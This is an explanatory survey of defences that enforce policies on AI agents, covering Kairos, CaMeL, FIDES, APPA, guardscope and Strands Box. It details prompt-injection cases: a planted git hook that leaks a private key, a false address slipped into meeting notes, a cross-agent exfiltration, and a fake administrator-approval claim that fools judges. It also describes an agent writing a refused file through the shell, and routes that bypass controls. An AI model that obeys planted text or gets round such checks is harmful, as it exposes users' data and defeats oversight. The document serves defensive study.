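A company might want a program that warns it when a set of rules can never block anything, which usually indicates a mistake. A gate can enforce rules that use two counters which go up and down and can be tested for zero, but Ray proves that no program can give this warning correctly for every set of such rules. Such a program does exist for a more limited language, in which counters only go up and each test compares one counter with a fixed number. That language is enough for daily caps, rate limits, logins and revocation.

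### A payment that needs a confirmation afterwards

Suppose the user adds the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. A gate that has to decide at once cannot enforce it:

1. The agent proposes a payment.
2. The gate has to allow it. The agent may be about to send the confirmation, and a transparent gate cannot block an obedient agent.
3. The money leaves the account, and the agent never sends the confirmation.

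This rule has no bad prefix, because however long the recipient has waited, the confirmation could still come.

The user can often choose a similar rule that is a safety property. One example is "No payment before the customer has confirmed it", which is why the airline's gates could require a customer's "yes" before a change. Another is "No second payment until the agent has sent a confirmation of the first", which allows at most one unconfirmed payment. If the task has a definite end, the scaffold can also refuse to accept it as finished while a confirmation is missing, though the agent could still run out of steps before sending one.

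A monitor that can hold actions back can also withhold the payment, report to the agent that it went through, and release it when the agent sends the confirmation. If the agent never sends the confirmation, the monitor never releases the payment. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), compare this to a database transaction, in which no change becomes permanent until the whole set of changes is valid. They call a monitor that can suppress actions and insert them later an edit automaton.

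Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can enforce renewal properties, provided that a program can check whether any finite trace is valid and that doing nothing is allowed. A renewal property is a rule under which an infinite trace is valid exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes are valid. In the payment example, an infinite trace must keep returning to a point where no confirmation is missing, and each time it does, the monitor can release the actions it is holding.

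Enforcement can fail if every payment needs its own confirmation, because an agent that always starts a new payment before confirming the previous one always has an unconfirmed payment. A real payment system could probably release each payment together with its confirmation, since the order of unrelated payments rarely matters. The proof does not cover that approach because it requires the monitor to preserve the original order.

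To hold back an action, the monitor must also be able to imitate its result. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot pretend to send an e-mail, wait for the reply and then decide not to send it.

### Holding effects back with Kairos

Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, use the same technique on AI agents, mainly to gather evidence before making a decision. The agent runs in a virtual machine, and Kairos controls the machine's files and network connections from outside. A tool call and a script that the agent wrote itself both reach Kairos as file operations and network requests, so neither can bypass it. Kairos has three possible responses:

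- It refuses an effect that an explicit rule forbids.
- It releases an effect if the values that steer it, such as the recipient, come from a trusted source and the destination may receive the data.
- It defers everything else.

Hempel and colleagues illustrate deferral with a coding agent that is setting up a project:

1. The agent reads a guide written by an attacker, which tells it to install a hook, a script that runs whenever someone commits code.
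2. The hook does not come from a trusted source, but honest guides include hooks too. Kairos defers the change and applies it only to a copy of the project that the agent works on.
3. The agent continues and commits some code. The hook runs and tries to send the user's private key to the attacker, and Kairos refuses the request.
4. A second language model reviews the deferred change in the light of this attempt and discards the hook.

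A gate that had to decide at step 2 would either have broken honest installations or let the hook in.

Kairos can also hold a network request and give the agent a stand-in reply if the agent only needs to know that the request succeeded. If the agent needs the real answer, such as the content of a web page, the second model has to decide immediately. Kairos cannot erase a discarded action from the agent's context, so it tells the agent that the action never took place.

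Hempel and colleagues guarantee that every effect passes through Kairos, that no effect becomes irreversible before Kairos releases it, and that a refused effect never becomes visible outside. These guarantees hold even for a hostile agent, as long as the virtual machine has no other exits and Kairos works correctly. They do not cover traffic to the company that supplies the agent's model. They also do not ensure that Kairos releases the right effects, which only tests can show.

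The tests use AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks with instructions from an attacker planted in the data, and two benchmarks based on it:

| Test | Successful attacks, no defence → Kairos | Harmless tasks completed, no defence → Kairos |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 47.0% → 2.7% | 82.7% → 85.1% |
| AgentDyn, open-ended tasks, GPT-4o | 37.8% → 1.7% | 53.3% → 51.7% |
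| AutoDojo, attacker adapts to the defence, GPT-4o mini | 52.4% → 8.8% | 66.7% → 65.3% |

Hempel and colleagues ran each configuration once, so the small differences in completed tasks may be due to chance. Progent, which checks each tool call as the agent makes it, allowed 11.5% of the attacks in AgentDojo, and agents using it completed 78.2% of the harmless tasks.

When Kairos refused everything it would otherwise have deferred, it stopped about as many attacks but completed only 42.7% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks. Deferral and the second model therefore recover about half of the agent's usefulness. Because this version removes both at once, the comparison does not separate the benefit of waiting for evidence from the benefit of having a model that can approve effects. Testing a version in which the model decides every doubtful effect immediately would have separated the two.

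Kairos uses 17.7% more tokens on harmless tasks and 33.6% more under attack, and it adds about two milliseconds to each file operation or request. The drawback is larger for open-ended tasks under attack, where the share completed fell from 55.5% to 37.1%. Later steps often depend on an effect that Kairos is still holding. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their usefulness, and those that continued past two or more kept 62%.

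The attacks that still succeeded on AutoDojo targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow the instructions in a document. The second model treated the attacker's text in that document as part of what the user wanted.

The benchmarks are also easier for Kairos than a real deployment would be. They simulate tools inside a single program, so Hempel and colleagues had to connect Kairos through an adapter that passes on each tool's name and arguments. At the boundary of a virtual machine, Kairos would see only files and requests and would probably have to defer more.

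### Judging whether an e-mail contains personal data

The personal-data rule is a safety property, since the violation happens when the e-mail goes out. A gate could enforce it perfectly if it could identify which e-mails contain personal data. Code can compare the recipient with the approved list and recognise a card number, but it cannot reliably recognise a sentence about a colleague's illness. The gate therefore needs a model to check the text of e-mails to unapproved recipients for personal data.

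Ray's judges give each action a risk score, and the gate blocks any action that scores at or above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces the miss rate (the share of violations that get through) but raises the false-block rate (the share of harmless actions, such as harmless e-mails, that the gate stops). The two stages of Claude Code's auto mode involve the same trade-off.

For any given information, there is a best possible trade-off between the two rates. Ray takes this from a classical theorem by Neyman and Pearson, which implies that no combination of judges can do better with the same information. More information can improve the best possible judge, but a real judge may not use it. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of tool calls that were identical except for whether the instruction came from the user or from untrusted data. A judge with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised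 call the higher score in 116 pairs. A judge with 3 billion parameters did so in only 15 pairs and gave both calls the same score in the rest.

Even a low miss rate adds up. If the judge misses a fraction $\beta$ of violations and the agent makes $H$ independent attempts to break the rule, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1-(1-\beta)^H.$$

If a judge misses 1% of violations, the chance that at least one of 50 rule-breaking attempts gets through is $1-0.99^{50}$, or about 39%. To keep that chance below 5%, the judge would have to miss no more than about one violation in 1,000. If only one e-mail in 100 breaks the rule, the chance over 50 e-mails is about 0.5%, even with a 1% miss rate.

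Real attempts are rarely independent. An attacker who finds wording that deceives the judge can keep using it, and an agent that retries a blocked e-mail unchanged will usually be refused again.

### What a calibration certificate promises

A company can choose the threshold by testing the judge on known violations, a method called conformal calibration. Suppose it accepts a 5% risk that a session with up to 50 steps includes a violation. It divides the risk by the number of steps, which leaves 0.1% for each. It then sorts the judge's scores for $n$ known violations from lowest to highest and takes the one at position

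$$\left\lfloor (n+1)\times\frac{0.05}{50}\right\rfloor$$

as the threshold. If the position is zero, the gate has to block everything. In this example, the company needs at least 999 known violations before the gate can allow a single e-mail that it has to judge. Calibrating on whole sessions avoids dividing the risk by 50, but then the recorded sessions must be representative of future ones.

The certificate guarantees an average risk of at most 5%, however the judge's scores are distributed. This average is taken over the different samples of examples a company might collect, so a company with an unrepresentative sample can face a higher risk. The guarantee also holds only if future violations are of the same kind as the collected ones.

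Ray tested the method with 23 judges on 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, 35 of which were attackers' goals. With a 5% target for a single step, every judge blocked everything, because half of the 35 violations were too few to set a threshold. With a 10% target, the judge Gemma 2 9B missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless instructions.

The results were much better on 60 tool calls that Ray collected and labelled, some of which concerned personal data. With the same 10% target, a judge with 7 billion parameters missed 6.4% of violations and blocked only 3% of harmless calls. Part of the difference may come from the AgentDojo items, which are instructions without the surrounding conversation. Some attackers' goals look harmless unless the judge's input shows who wrote them.

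### How attackers and the gate itself can void the certificate

An attacker can change the text the judge reads without changing what the action does. Ray left the threshold at 0.5 and extended each of the 35 violations with a 16-token claim that an administrator had approved the action. The miss rate clearly rose for 8 of 11 judges, by 20 to 60 percentage points. For Gemma 2 9B, it rose from 23% to 80%.

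Two Claude 4.5 models missed fewer violations with the added claim than without it, although the difference could be due to chance. Newer models may resist such claims better, but the claim was a single fixed sentence, and a real attacker would try many.

If an attacker can raise the miss rate by at most $\eta$ at each step, the certified risk over $H$ steps rises from 5% to $0.05+H\eta$. Over 50 steps, an increase of two percentage points per step pushes this bound above 100%, where it guarantees nothing. A company could compensate with a stricter threshold if it knew the largest possible $\eta$, but nobody has a method for finding that maximum across every way of rewording a text. This attack doesn't affect the transfer cap or the revocation rule, because they don't depend on the judge.

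The gate can also invalidate the certificate by changing what the agent does next. Ray describes two systems that behave identically as long as the gate allows everything. After a block, one stops and the other proposes a new violation. The two look the same in records made without a gate, so a company has to test the agent with the gate switched on. The certificate remains valid if violations after a block are of the same kind as the calibration examples, but an agent looking for a way around the block may well produce different ones.

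To test a gate in operation, Ray ran a small Qwen agent on AgentDojo with planted instructions, using two judges with different thresholds:

| Judge | Tool calls blocked | Successful attacks in 949 runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| 3 billion parameters, threshold 0.5 | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |
| 7 billion parameters, threshold 0.7 | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |

The smaller judge stopped most attacks by blocking most of what the agent did. The larger one interfered much less, but its effect on attacks could be due to chance.

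Ray then compared 389 matching runs with and without each gate. The smaller judge prevented 34 attacks, but 5 others succeeded only when the gate was on. For the larger judge, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking changes the agent's later behaviour. This is plausible, but results also varied without a gate, where attacks on these tasks succeeded 45 times in the original runs and 38 times in the repetition. The almost even split for the larger judge is about what random variation alone would produce. Comparing two sets of runs without a gate would have shown how much of the split was random.

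A user who cannot accept these error rates can replace the personal-data rule with a stricter one that code can decide, such as a ban on e-mail to unapproved recipients. Schneider notes that a monitor enforcing a stricter rule also enforces the weaker one, but may stop harmless actions too. Under this ban, for example, the assistant could no longer answer a stranger's question about opening hours. A less restrictive option is to track where the data in an e-mail came from, so that the gate does not have to judge the text.

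## CaMeL and the tracking of untrusted data

Suppose the user asks the e-mail and payments assistant to pay a supplier's invoice. The assistant is allowed to make payments, the amount is below the daily cap, and the assistant pays the account printed on the invoice. If an attacker has changed the account number on the invoice, the call still passes every check even though one of its arguments came from untrusted text, and the attacker gets the money. Most of the attacks that got past Progent's automatic permissions in the banking test worked this way.

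A gate can catch such a call if it has a record of where each argument came from. Information-flow control, which dates from the 1970s, attaches a label to every piece of data and checks the labels before a program uses the data. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) applied this technique to agents in CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind.

### Two models and an interpreter

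CaMeL extends an earlier proposal, the dual LLM pattern, whose inventor describes both designs in a blog post. As Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains, the pattern uses a privileged model that has tools but never sees untrusted text, and a quarantined model that reads untrusted text but has no tools. Its flaw is that the quarantined model still supplies values, such as an e-mail address, and planted text can change them. CaMeL adds labels to catch this:

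1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. It never sees what the tools return.
2. Where the program needs to extract something from text, it calls the quarantined model, which has to return a value of a fixed type.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It labels every value with its sources and its permitted readers, and a value derived from others inherits their restrictions.
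4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs that tool's policy, a short Python function that examines the arguments and their labels and allows or denies the call.

### Sending the meeting notes to Bob

A simplified version of an example from the CaMeL paper shows the labels at work. The user writes, "Send the notes from the last meeting to Bob. His address is in the notes." An attacker who can edit the notes has planted two lines. One tells the assistant to e-mail the payroll file to an outside address, and the other gives a false address for Bob. The privileged model writes roughly this program:

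```
notes   = get_meeting_notes("last")
address = ask_quarantined("Find Bob's e-mail address", notes)
send_email(to=address, body=notes)
```

| Value | Source | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| `"last"` | The user's request | Anyone |
| `notes` | A file that outsiders can edit | People who were at the meeting |
| `address` | The same file, through the quarantined model | People who were at the meeting |

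A policy for `send_email` might require that the recipient's address come from the user or the user's address book, and that the recipient be allowed to read the email's body.

The payroll line has no effect, because the privileged model finished writing the program before anything opened the notes, and the quarantined model has no tool for sending files. The quarantined model may well return the false address, but `address` is labeled with the notes file as its source, so the policy blocks the call or requires the user's approval. The same would happen with Bob's real address, since the label records where an address came from, not whether it is correct.

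If the program instead looks Bob up in the address book, the address comes from a trusted source. Bob was at the meeting, so the interpreter sends the e-mail, which still contains both planted lines.

### What CaMeL guarantees

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) state the guarantee that untrusted data can influence which of the program's existing branches the interpreter takes but cannot add a step. For example, if the program said to send the notes to Carol whenever Bob is on leave, an attacker could get them sent to Carol by writing that Bob is on leave, but could not make the program send the payroll file. The label policies separately limit what data each permitted step may use.

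Neither part ensures that the notes are accurate. If the user had asked for a summary, planted text could lead the quarantined model to report that the attendees approved a contract they had rejected. Bob would then receive the false summary from a colleague's real account. A policy could require the message body to contain only trusted data, but then the assistant could never send these notes to anyone.

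CaMeL also trusts the user's request, and the privileged model can misread it. Some leaks also bypass the labels. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives the example of a loop that sends a server a number of requests equal to a secret number. Anyone who can read the server's log can learn the secret by counting the requests, although no request contained it.

The guarantee covers a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents, planted an instruction in a database of job applicants, and asked the system to send someone a summary of the applicants on Slack. One agent read the database, and the coordinating agent put the resulting summary into its message to a third agent, which handled notifications. The third agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its privileged model read the planted instruction and wrote a program with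 an extra step that emailed the data to the attacker. The fix is to send instructions and data between agents through separate channels and to keep the labels on the data.

### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo's four simulated settings contain 97 harmless user tasks and 35 attacker goals. Pairing each task with each goal from the same setting gives 949 attack cases. Code then checks whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal.

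Tallam and Miller, who work at a security start-up, cite a completion rate of 67% for CaMeL, which comes from the first version of the CaMeL paper. The revised version reports 77%, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens as ordinary tool calling.

Other groups have measured larger losses. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences on five models, using attacks that adapt to the defence. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but on four of the models it also reduced task completion the most. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for teams of agents, where it lowered success by an average of 21.6 points across five models. For the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the average loss was 13.4 points. The researchers had switched off all label policies, so the loss came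 from writing the program in advance. The privileged model has to write code that parses a tool's result before it has seen one, and CaMeL did reasonably well only after the researchers had documented the format of every result.

Their attack results come from a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents:

| Model | Successful attacks, no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL with separate channels |
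|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 of AgentDojo's fixed attacks without any defence, so these attacks can no longer show what protection CaMeL adds to such a model. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that the model is safe, because in large tests attackers who adapt their wording have succeeded against every frontier model.

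### FIDES and labels in an ordinary agent loop

Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) present in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, keeps the usual loop, in which the model chooses one tool call at a time. Each piece of data has a label $(R,t)$, where $R$ is the set of permitted readers and $t$ is 1 for trusted data and 0 for untrusted data. When the model combines two pieces, the result gets the label

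$$(R_1\cap R_2,\;\min(t_1,t_2)).$$

If Ana, Ben and Cem may read one document and Ben, Cem and Dora another, only Ben and Cem may read a summary of both. The model's whole context also has such a label. FIDES applies two main policies, depending on the tool. It allows a consequential action only if the context and arguments are trusted, and it allows data to be sent out only if every recipient may read it.

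In a plain loop, one untrusted e-mail would make the context untrusted and block every later payment. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables and shows the model only their names. The model can pass a variable to another tool, have a quarantined model extract something from it, or open it. Opening it gives the model the text, but the context takes on the text's label. In CaMeL, the privileged model can never open such a variable.

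Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Their attack counts leave out cases they judged AgentDojo had scored wrongly, such as calls the policy had blocked.

| | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% | 0 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% | 0 |

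Across the four settings, the ordinary agent averages 84% without label checks and 42% with them, while FIDES averages 50%. Hiding text in variables thus recovers only 8 of the 42 points lost to the checks. With o1, a stronger reasoning model of the time, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 points to 16. With the checks off, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES, because nothing stopped the model from opening a variable and following the instructions inside.

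### Recovery after a refusal

An agent that has opened an untrusted page cannot regain its permissions by reading something trustworthy, since combining labels only ever narrows them. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, built a system that looks for a legitimate way forward when it refuses a call. It tells the agent which of these remedies would clear the obstacle:

- The agent completes a required earlier step.
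- An authority, which can be a person, a fixed rule or another model, approves this exact call once. The approval does not extend to any later call.
- A registered program cleans the data, for example by removing secrets.
- The agent does the reading in a child branch, a temporary copy of itself.

Suppose a support agent has to read a bug report on a public website and then update an internal database. The agent first defines a form with a ticket number, a severity and a component, where the severity and component must come from closed lists. It then creates a child agent, which reads the page and fills in the form. APPA discards the rest of the child's conversation. The parent receives three short values and keeps its permissions. An instruction planted in the page can still make the child report a severe bug as minor, so the company has to decide in advance whether to treat such values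 as trusted.

Before running a call, APPA also calculates the label that the call would produce. This matters for a tool that reads a confidential ledger and e-mails it in one operation, because a check on the agent's label before the call would find nothing confidential and allow the e-mail.

Kravchenko and colleagues ran 6,600 episodes with three 2026 models. None of the attacks succeeded in the 1,320 episodes that APPA guarded, though those episodes reuse only 44 task designs. On Bench-Corp, a set of 20 office scenarios, APPA completed 87% to 91% of tasks. Two FIDES configurations completed 36% to 46% and let 26% to 35% of attacks succeed. This comparison is a poor guide to FIDES because the researchers configured FIDES themselves, without policies for several things Bench-Corp tests, such as the exact recipient.

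The removal test is more informative. With GPT-5.6 Luna, completion fell from 88% to 56.5% without child branches and to 35% without the suggested remedies, but no attack succeeded in either case. Blocking therefore provided the security, while most of the completed work depended on recovery.

Prudentia, a Microsoft system built on FIDES, asks the user to endorse data as trustworthy. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) gives the example of an e-mail that requests ten actions. If the agent reads the e-mail as untrusted text, the user has to approve each action separately. If the user first endorses the e-mail, the agent can do all ten without asking again. With o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo's tasks without any human decision, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. With o4-mini, it nearly halved the number of human decisions over the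 whole benchmark, from 36.8 to 19.2.

Kolluri and colleagues ran these tests without human participants, assuming that a user would approve whatever a successful task needed and stop any attack. Endorsing a document is also riskier than approving a single action, because one careless approval makes every instruction planted in the document trusted.

### Who writes the label policies

CaMeL needs a policy function for each tool. Willison quotes its developers' admission that users have to write and maintain these policies, and he is nervous about any design that requires this of ordinary users. Tallam and Miller expect a company with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules.

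Somebody also has to decide which data is untrusted. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. This is convenient in a benchmark, but a company doesn't know in advance where its attackers will write. APPA lets a company start with unlabelled tools. It treats their results as unknown, and the agent can use those results until a sensitive call depends on the missing label. APPA then refuses the call unless a registered procedure can supply the label.

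A model can also write the rules for each request. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) has a model read only trusted input, mainly the request, and decide which sources may fill each sensitive argument. If the user says to follow Alice's e-mail, a payee may come from a message that the mail system has authenticated as Alice's, but not from an unauthenticated message in her name. Ordinary code then enforces the rule. On AgentDyn's open-ended tasks with GPT-4o mini, ROPE reduced attack success from 49.6% to 0.3%, but completion of harmless tasks also fell, from 46.7% to 36.7%. Progent completed only 6.7% of the harmless tasks. Planted text never reaches the model that writes the rules, but that model can still misunderstand the user.

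### Tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads

CaMeL's separation rules out tasks such as "do everything on my to-do list", because nobody can write the program before reading the list. FIDES handles such tasks poorly. Costa and colleagues classify about 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks as dependent on data in this sense. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Opening the file makes the context untrusted, so the policy blocks the payment that the instructions call for. Costa and colleagues regard these failures as intended, since the policy cannot distinguish the user's file from an attacker's.

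FIDES has a partial solution for simple choices. Suppose the user wants a calendar entry if any of the last three e-mails contains a meeting request. The quarantined model can answer only yes or no, so an attacker controls a single bit, and a policy may allow that much influence. The quarantined model then extracts the date and participants into a variable that the main model never opens. An attacker could still get a false meeting added to the calendar. Costa and colleagues left these restricted answers out of their AgentDojo tests because few of its tasks need them.

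Programs are much longer when the agent operates a computer through its screen, because the privileged model has to anticipate what each screen might show. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports an average of 4.9 tool calls per program on AgentDojo. For computer use, the average was 19.8 with a basic version and 41.1 with one that verifies each step. The extra branches let the agent recover from surprises, but they also give an attacker more paths to choose from.

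A long program may do a lot of work before a policy blocks its last step. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks every path through a CaMeL program before it starts. For example, if a program would disconnect a computer from the network without the required approval, the checker finds the faulty path and the privileged model can try to repair the program. The checker treats every loop as if it could run any number of times, so it also rejects some safe programs.

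### Labels that spread

A model's output could depend on anything in its context, so a cautious system labels the output with the restrictions of everything the model has read. An answer based on only one of twenty documents carries the labels of all twenty. Eventually every value has every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls label explosion.

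The problem gets worse if the agent remembers things between requests. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a user who has an agent save an invoice on Monday and tells it on Tuesday to "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday". If the label isn't saved with the invoice, the attacker's account number looks like the agent's own knowledge. SPA stores the label with the invoice and shows the planning model only a description of what it has saved. Attack success was 0% on AgentDojo and 0.2% on a version with several linked requests. But turning on the label checks cut the completion of harmless tasks from 53.0% to 29.0% on the original benchmark and from 62.5% to 35.3% on the linked one. Most of the loss came from plans that, like paying an invoice, used a tool's result in a consequential action.

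Child branches stop untrusted text from spreading into the main context. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) uses a similar separation, but the sub-agent that reads untrusted data keeps its tools, and labels restrict what it may do afterwards. A sandbox with history-based rules is coarser because it records what the agent has done but not where each value came from.

Another approach is to estimate which inputs influenced a call and drop the labels of the rest. *Sightline* (2026) did this for an agent running on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. It removed half of the unnecessary labels, but in 3.9% of episodes it also dropped a label it should have kept. None of 34 attack calls got past a FIDES-style policy that relied on the reduced labels. However, an attacker who can make an influential input look irrelevant could get its label removed.

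## Strands Box and the question of which actions a check can see

CaMeL's labels restrict an agent only while its actions go through CaMeL's interpreter. LeanGuard and SoundGate depend on the same condition. Gemini CLI failed to meet it when its file tool refused to write a file and the agent wrote the file through the shell instead. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, November 2026) describes a way to find such gaps. It lists the routes by which a model's decision can take effect, then identifies which of them pass through each point where a company might put a check.

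### Fifteen routes and eight placements

The list has 15 routes. Some are ordinary tool calls, sent to a tool server over HTTP or a connection within the same machine. On other routes, the agent starts a separate program, opens a network connection directly or delegates work to another agent. On one route, the scaffold writes files straight from the model's reply, without a tool call. Toyoda and colleagues compiled the list from real scaffolds and refined it in discussion with AI models, so it may not be complete.

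A control checks an action if the action's route passes through the point where the control makes its decisions. An action that takes another route bypasses the control unless something outside the policy, such as a firewall, blocks it. For some combinations of control and route, the outcome depends on how a company connects the parts.

| Where the control sits | Checked | Blocked by other means | Depends on set-up | Bypassed | What the control can read |
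|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | Nothing |
| Gateway in front of HTTP tool servers | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 | The whole request |
| The same, with direct network access blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 | The whole request |
| The same, with local tool servers also behind the gateway | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 | The whole request |
| The scaffold's own permission rules | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 | Tool name, arguments, session |
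| Permission rules plus an HTTP gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 | All of the above |
| Policy engine inside the scaffold's process | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 | Argument values |
| Operating-system kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 | File paths, network addresses, process history |

The kernel covers by far the most routes but has the least information about each action. When an agent reads a file through a tool server, the gateway receives the tool's name and the file's path. The kernel records only that some process opened that path, mixed in with the activity of unrelated programs. A refund limit is easy to write at the gateway because the request contains the amount. The kernel records the same refund only as a connection to the payment service.

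Five routes bypass every check placed outside the kernel: operations that a tool's own code performs directly, helper programs on the same machine, jobs handed to a scheduler, background processes that outlive the call that started them, and requests that a tool server sends back to the scaffold.

Toyoda and colleagues conclude that combining controls outside the kernel adds information but not coverage. This is true of those five routes, but their table contains a counterexample. Permission rules miss direct network connections, which a gateway with blocked network access stops, so adding such a gateway to permission rules increases coverage.

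In this scheme, CaMeL, FIDES, APPA and Progent are policy engines inside the scaffold's process, so they check five of the 15 routes. Toyoda and colleagues classified these four from documentation and did not test them.

### What the test runs confirmed

Toyoda and colleagues set up each placement with real software, including a gateway from Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, and ran the same 15 actions every time. These 15 actions cover only four of the 15 routes: tool calls over HTTP, tool calls over a local connection, operations that a tool's own code performs directly, and direct network connections. The results for the other 11 routes, including every "depends on set-up" entry, rest on analysis alone. No language model took part. A test program replayed the actions through a real scaffold in these steps:

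1. It submits one action that the control must refuse. The run starts only if the control refuses the action and logs the refusal.
2. It makes the scaffold carry out the 15 actions.
3. A separate sensor in the kernel records what actually happens.
4. It compares the control's log with the kernel's record. If an effect has no matching decision, the action bypassed the control. If the log contains a refusal, the kernel's record has to confirm that the action did not happen.

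A control's log doesn't record calls that never reach the control. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification has this weakness when the host fails to submit a call, and step 4 would expose the weakness.

Seven of the 15 actions were tool calls, and the scaffold's permission rules and Microsoft's gateway together checked all seven. The other eight wrote files, started processes, read credentials or opened network connections, and took effect without a check.

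The kernel-level control was ActPlane, a research system. It checked seven of those eight actions and none of the tool calls. The eighth action was a kind of network traffic that ActPlane does not yet monitor. It stopped one of the seven it checked, a process that the policy forbade.

The 13 routes are therefore the most that an ideal kernel control could check. Toyoda and colleagues write that the runs confirmed their predictions at every placement, but ActPlane missed two tool-call routes that a kernel control could in principle check. Both kinds of control together would probably have covered 14 of the 15 actions, but the researchers did not run them together.

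guardscope also does not measure whether a control decides correctly. An action counts as checked even if a badly written policy allows it.

### Four checkpoints inside a sandbox

AWS released Strands Box in October 2026 in an attempt to combine the kernel's coverage with a gateway's ability to interpret each action. According to Help Net Security's *Strands Box*, the tool is free, open source and still a developer preview. It runs only on Macs with Apple silicon, though AWS plans a Linux version.

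Strands Box runs the agent in a sandbox built on Seatbelt, the mechanism in macOS that limits what a process can reach. Marc Brooker, an AWS engineer, describes the sandbox's job as guaranteeing that "the policy layer is the only way out of the box". The sandbox doesn't need to know what an action means. It only has to close every exit except four checkpoints:

- a shell interpreter, which runs the agent's commands
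- a Python interpreter, which runs its scripts
- a broker for MCP tools
- a gateway for network traffic

Each checkpoint sends each action to a single policy engine, which denies anything that no rule permits. Because the interpreters run the agent's code themselves, a rule can apply to a command or file access even inside a script.

The rules are written in Dogwood, a language that AWS released in August. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains that AWS's earlier language, Cedar, evaluates each request without considering what happened before. Dogwood adds conditions on the agent's earlier actions. For example, a rule can allow an agent to publish code only after the tests have passed, or limit its payments to $100 a day.

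All four checkpoints write to one event history, so an action recorded at one can affect a decision at another. In AWS's demonstration, an agent is allowed to post to Slack three times in ten minutes. A fourth attempt returns an error that names the rule, so the agent can respond by waiting.

### No outbound requests after reading customer data

Suppose the lamp shop has an agent analyse its returns and wants to keep customer records off the internet. In simplified notation, its policy could be:

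```
permit  web requests to approved sites
permit  reads of files in customer-data/
permit  writes to the project folder
forbid  web requests
        when, within the last 24 hours, the agent
        asked to read a file in customer-data/
```

A forbid rule overrides any permit. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* uses the same pattern to make two banking actions mutually exclusive. A session could go like this:

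| What the agent does | Deciding checkpoint | Relevant history | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A shell command downloads a guide to making charts | Network gateway | None | Allow |
| 2. A Python script reads `customer-data/returns.csv` | Python interpreter | None | Allow and record |
| 3. A shell command requests another page of the guide | Network gateway | The read in step 2 | Refuse |
| 4. A Python script requests the same page | Network gateway | The read in step 2 | Refuse |
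| 5. A Python script saves a chart in the project folder | Python interpreter | No rule against it | Allow |

The shared history makes step 3 possible, because the gateway's own records would not show that a Python script had read a file.

The refusal in step 3 is probably a false alarm, since the agent was only trying to read a page. The history shows that the agent read customer data, but not whether the request contains any. CaMeL would label the data itself, so it could let a harmless request through. The coarser rule causes few problems for a job that can download everything it needs before opening the records.

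As with Schneider's similar rule, the shop also has to cover every way to send a message. An MCP tool that posts to a chat service may not count as a web request, so the rule should name such tools too. If the agent's calls to its own language model go through the gateway, the shop has to exempt the model's provider or the agent will stop working at step 3. With that exemption, the provider may receive customer data.

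### Writing rules about earlier events

Dogwood distinguishes between a request, which the engine records when it authorises an action, and a response, which it records after the action succeeds. A rule that counts responses can fail when an agent takes several actions at once. In an AWS example reported by InfoQ, three transfers of $2,000 arrive together under a cap of $5,000. A rule that adds up responses allows all three because none has completed yet, while a rule that adds up requests refuses the third. The customer-data rule above counts requests for the same reason, so it applies from the moment the agent asks for the file.

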